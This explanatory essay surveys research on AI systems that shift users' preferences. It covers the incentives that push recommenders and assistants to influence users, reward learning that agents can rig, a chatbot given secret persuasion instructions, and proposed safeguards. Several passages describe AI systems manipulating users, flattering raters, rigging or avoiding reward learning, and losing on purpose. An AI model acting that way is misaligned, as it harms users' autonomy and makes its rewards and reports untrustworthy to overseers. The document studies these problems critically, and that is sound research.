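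The system's actions can change the person as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that happen while they are in another, as when someone sober judges what they wanted while drunk. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content, which I call a push, turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

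| | Score for doing nothing | Score for a push |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob holds at that moment. His original self scores the first push at −100, but by the next step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores every further push at +100. Over H steps, the totals are:

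Always pushing = −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

Always doing nothing = 10H

Over two steps, pushing scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three, pushing scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his original wishes.

Carroll and colleagues define influence formally by comparison with the "natural reward evolution", the probability of each sequence of cognitive states if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. Bob would stay in his original state if left alone, so an objective that uses his current preferences creates this incentive over three or more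 steps.

By this definition, influence can be good or bad. Consider a second example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she approves of them, even for evenings when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to pushing Bob, but any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

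One could object that the numbers omit second-order preferences, such as Diana's wish to be someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a move from one cognitive state to another. Adding second-order preferences might distinguish the two cases, but a designer would have to learn them from people the system may already have influenced.

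### Eight objectives

When a person's preferences can change, the designer has to decide which of them should count. Including the person's cognitive state in the description of the world doesn't avoid this decision, because the designer still has to choose which version of the person evaluates each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. In the table, Bob begins in his original state and the system plans over three steps.

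| Objective | How it scores a history | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each step | Push | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Push | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early preferences or make the later self miserable |
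| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each step without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving the person's preferences beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but allowing only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Do nothing | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
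| Myopic reward | By current preferences, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires the designer to say which self is right |
| ParetoUD | By every reachable self, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Do nothing | May rule out everything except inaction |

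Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. It favours pushing Bob even when the system plans only one step ahead, because the score depends only on his preferences after the push. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are closer to real-time reward. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how companies train these systems.

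Initial reward protects Bob only because the system learned his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it had learned them afterwards, it would keep steering him towards conspiracy theories, and would steer him back if he lost interest. Retraining the system periodically might not help, because each time he would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot could do similar damage if it learned the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought and then encouraged those patterns.

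A system that serves only someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. The paper illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and will score every further step of that life at −10. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one for ever. It has to change Derek because that is the only way to give his earlier self what he wanted. Scaling up the −10 would make the outcome arbitrarily bad for his later self.

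Natural shifts reward has the same flaw. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the objective still scores his life as a poet by the preferences he would have had if he had never become one.

The ParetoUD objective is meant to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves, each of which has its own reward function. It first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that its expected total reward is at least as high as inaction's under every reward function the person could come to have. It then rules out any of these policies that another one beats for at least one self without doing worse for the rest. The system can therefore influence the person's preferences, but only if no self would rate the policy worse than inaction.

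Agreement may be hard to get. Bob's original self gives three steps of inaction a total of 30, and replacing any of those steps with a push lowers the total by 110, so any push fails the test. The conspiracy theorist gives inaction −300, but inaction still passes because the test only requires a policy to do no worse than inaction. Diana's trainer must do nothing for the same reason. A more powerful system can also face more vetoes, because it can change a person in more ways and so needs approval from more selves, including selves the person will never become.

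Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward objective that avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. Their small, hand-built examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows every reward function the person could have, which a real system would have to learn. The problem arises even under this assumption, so it would remain if all the inference problems in learning preferences were solved.

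### Why changing the planning horizon isn't enough

Making systems short-sighted may help prevent them from influencing people, since a system planning over two steps leaves Bob alone. A system that plans over only ten steps can't learn in training to carry out a persuasion campaign that takes 20. It also has less time to make up for the reward it loses at first by changing someone.

With a longer horizon, influencing the person can raise the total score even if the first step scores very low. If Bob scored the first push at −10,000 instead of −100, pushing would still give a higher total from 113 steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with two possible reward functions, a change that can't be reversed, and actions whose effects aren't random. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best available without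 it, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence if the horizon is long enough.

But a system would choose some kinds of influence only if it looked a short way ahead. Suppose clickbait gets a news app a score of 3 on the first day and 1 a day afterwards, because readers lose trust in it, while honest headlines get 2 every day. If the app looks only one day ahead, it should use clickbait. Over three days, honest headlines score 6 in total and clickbait scores 5. YouTube explored looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

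So a longer horizon can protect readers from clickbait but expose Bob to conspiracy content. The readers come to dislike what happened, which eventually lowers the score, while Bob comes to like it. Looking further ahead won't reveal a harm if the person has changed and no longer considers it harmful. Short horizons don't prevent accidental influence either, since Ana's assistant changed her tastes while planning only one dinner at a time.

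### Learning processes that can be rigged

A system that is still learning someone's preferences can also gain by influencing the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child earns a reward of 10 for pursuing banking if it should be a banker, but 1 for pursuing medicine if it should be a doctor.

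Whether the child is learning anything depends on what the parents would say:

- **The parents always agree.** If both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. The learning process is "uninfluenceable", because facts outside the child's control determine the reward function.
- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The process is "riggable", meaning that the learner's own policy changes the reward function it should expect to learn.
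- **Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss.** The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is "unriggable". It is still influenceable, because when the parents happen to disagree, the choice of whom to ask settles the career.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

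Rigging can even lead an agent to do something that is worse by every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both careers, the child should still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. An agent may also avoid learning. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent whose parents would both have said "doctor". As long as it asked neither, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it valued collecting the banker's money at 5 points, half of the full 10. It avoided both parents and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward function, when it could have scored 0.9.

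In the usual example, Ana's favourite dish is worth 2 under either hypothesis, so the assistant gains nothing from steering her. But if a burger is worth 10 to Ana when she puts taste first, an assistant that scores itself by whatever it ends up believing does better if she turns out to put taste first. It could steer her that way by asking, "You love burgers, don't you?", or by not asking about her health.

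Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the incentive by having the agent maximise a counterfactual reward. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by tampering if it is instead told to maximise the reward someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, because its own note is no evidence of what that reward would have been. For Ana, this would mean the assistant serves the preferences she would have had without it.

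The assistant would have to estimate those preferences, which would get harder the longer Ana used it. The solution also conflicts with letting her correct it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. If Ana can tell the assistant that her tastes have changed, it could influence what she tells it. If she can't, it can't follow a change she made for good reasons. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable", but don't yet have one.

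### Penalising influence in a simulated recommender

A less strict approach is to allow influence but penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, a recommender offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's taste then moved towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy with what the recommender seemed likely to offer. The researchers made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could raise its engagement score by moving users' tastes there.

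A designer would want to know about such shifts before releasing a recommender. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on records of earlier recommendations and choices to predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. They approximated how a user's tastes would develop naturally by simulating random recommendations.

The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Ordinary training maximised only the first score, while penalised training gave all three equal weight. The table compares recommenders that looked one step ahead with ones that used reinforcement learning (RL) to plan over all ten steps.

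| Score by | One step, ordinary | RL, ordinary | One step, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL scored highest when judged by the tastes users had acquired, and lowest by the other two standards. By users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

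The penalty reversed this pattern. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company that earns money from engagement would notice. The sum of 16.05 is also less impressive than it looks, because penalised training maximises that sum directly. More encouragingly, the method still worked when the recommender trained only on users simulated by the neural network. The penalised version had a sum of 15.52 when tested on the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for the ordinary version.

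However, the network overestimated the sum for the ordinary, harmful recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true value. A designer relying on the network would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the harmful one was shifting people's preferences.

The study can't show how much real recommenders change people's tastes, because the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender does better by changing them. The method also needs a model of how tastes lead to choices. In the simulation, the method still worked when that model was somewhat wrong, but nobody can check its estimates of real users' tastes against the truth.

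### How much conversations change real people

Researchers can measure a system's influence on real people by randomly assigning some of them to use it and comparing them with people who don't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with a chatbot they built for everyday use. They gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it, then assigned some to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

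| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was well within the margin of error. Hidden persuasion had so little effect mainly because basic income rarely came up in conversations with the chatbot. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the people assigned to it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but the subject still never came up for 40% of them. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average effect would be only about 0.057 standard deviations.

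Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to have a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the political risk. That is reasonable for subjects people seldom raise, but less reassuring for an assistant that orders dinner, because it has a chance to persuade its user every evening. The two results also differ in timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended. In a separate test, they asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

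Conversations can also change people's preferences about whom to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a final sample of 944 people. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, those who had talked to an AI were more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted one at first. Because assignment was random, a prior liking for AI can't explain the increase.

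In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences about discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. As with Ana's salads, using the system made people more likely to choose it, even though nobody had told the AI to promote itself.

It is harder to say whether the change is bad. Some people may have discovered that an AI was more helpful than they expected, which is ordinary learning. But Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen the AI. Those who had wanted a person became more willing to choose an AI without finding it better than human support. If they then confide less in friends, they may have fewer chances to learn what they are missing.

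Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people either used search or had one of four kinds of chat with an AI, and rated their overall experience out of 5. Average ratings were between 4.03 and 4.16 for the four kinds of chat, and 3.85 for search. Ratings like these can't show whether a chat changed what someone wanted to buy, just as Alice's satisfaction can't show that her assistant talked her out of her goal.

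### When people want to change

People sometimes use a system because they want it to influence them. They hire tutors and therapists to change how they think, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that someone may practise an art form to appreciate it better. An assistant that had to leave Ana's tastes exactly as they would have been without it couldn't help her learn to like vegetables, even if she asked. This is a strong objection to banning all influence. But a user's request doesn't always justify influence, because Derek might well have asked for help in becoming a poet.

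The comparison with inaction can be hard to make because it may be unclear what inaction means. If the assistant doesn't order dinner, Ana might cook, use another app or go hungry, and her tastes would develop differently in each case. The comparison also depends on its starting date. If the designer resets the baseline to Ana's current tastes every month, each small shift could look harmless while the total kept growing. Carroll and colleagues reply that the comparison is still useful in theory, and that a designer who can't define inaction for some setting should be especially careful about influence there.

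Another option is to compare a system's influence with influence that people already accept. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which people give their views before and after discussing an issue using balanced information. It randomly assigns participants to discuss the same proposals with different language models, then compares their changes in attitude with those in the polls. This comparison makes sense for public policy, but no similar poll exists for Ana's dinners. Even for policy, matching the average change in a group doesn't show that a model treated each person fairly.

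Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target. They argue that a system should follow the norms of its role, as people expect of a doctor or teacher, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would learn Ana's preferences but wouldn't simply maximise them. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection or her own decision, without manipulating her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think companies already do something similar when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, because those questions are about standards for an assistant rather than what the rater wants.

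Role norms could explain why nudging Diana is acceptable and pushing Bob isn't, which we can't tell from the numbers alone. People expect a personal trainer, for example, to nudge clients who would rather stay on the couch. But the proposal needs an account of which changes are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that to society. Existing roles may also be a poor guide, because human assistants rarely, if ever, choose someone's dinner every night while also answering their questions about food, health and money.

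Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will shape people and want to govern how they do it. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
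- Its influence should stay within a budget.
- It shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on them.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The budget compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline that depends on the setting. For a teaching system, the baseline could be a human tutor rather than inaction. The distance from the baseline must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay below a second limit. If Ana's baseline is her original indifference, her distance from it grows by 0.1 with each salad, reaching 1.0 at the tenth, and the ten distances add up to 5.5. With a total limit of 5, the assistant would exceed the budget on the tenth salad.

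The formula doesn't do everything its designers intend. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but it restricts only how far preferences can be from the baseline, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below the limit. The total also keeps rising after the assistant stops, as long as Ana's tastes stay changed.

Looking back is also a weak safeguard, because the person judges what happened by the preferences they have at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him, just as he does under final reward. The constraint on factual beliefs could still protect him if the conspiracy theories are false. It wouldn't limit the effect of Ana's salads, since she can come to like a dish without believing anything untrue.

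In Ana's case, most of the protection has to come from the influence budget, but Kanwal and Tran do not specify its size or baseline. She could set both herself, preferably before she starts using the assistant, because her later choices may already reflect the assistant's influence.
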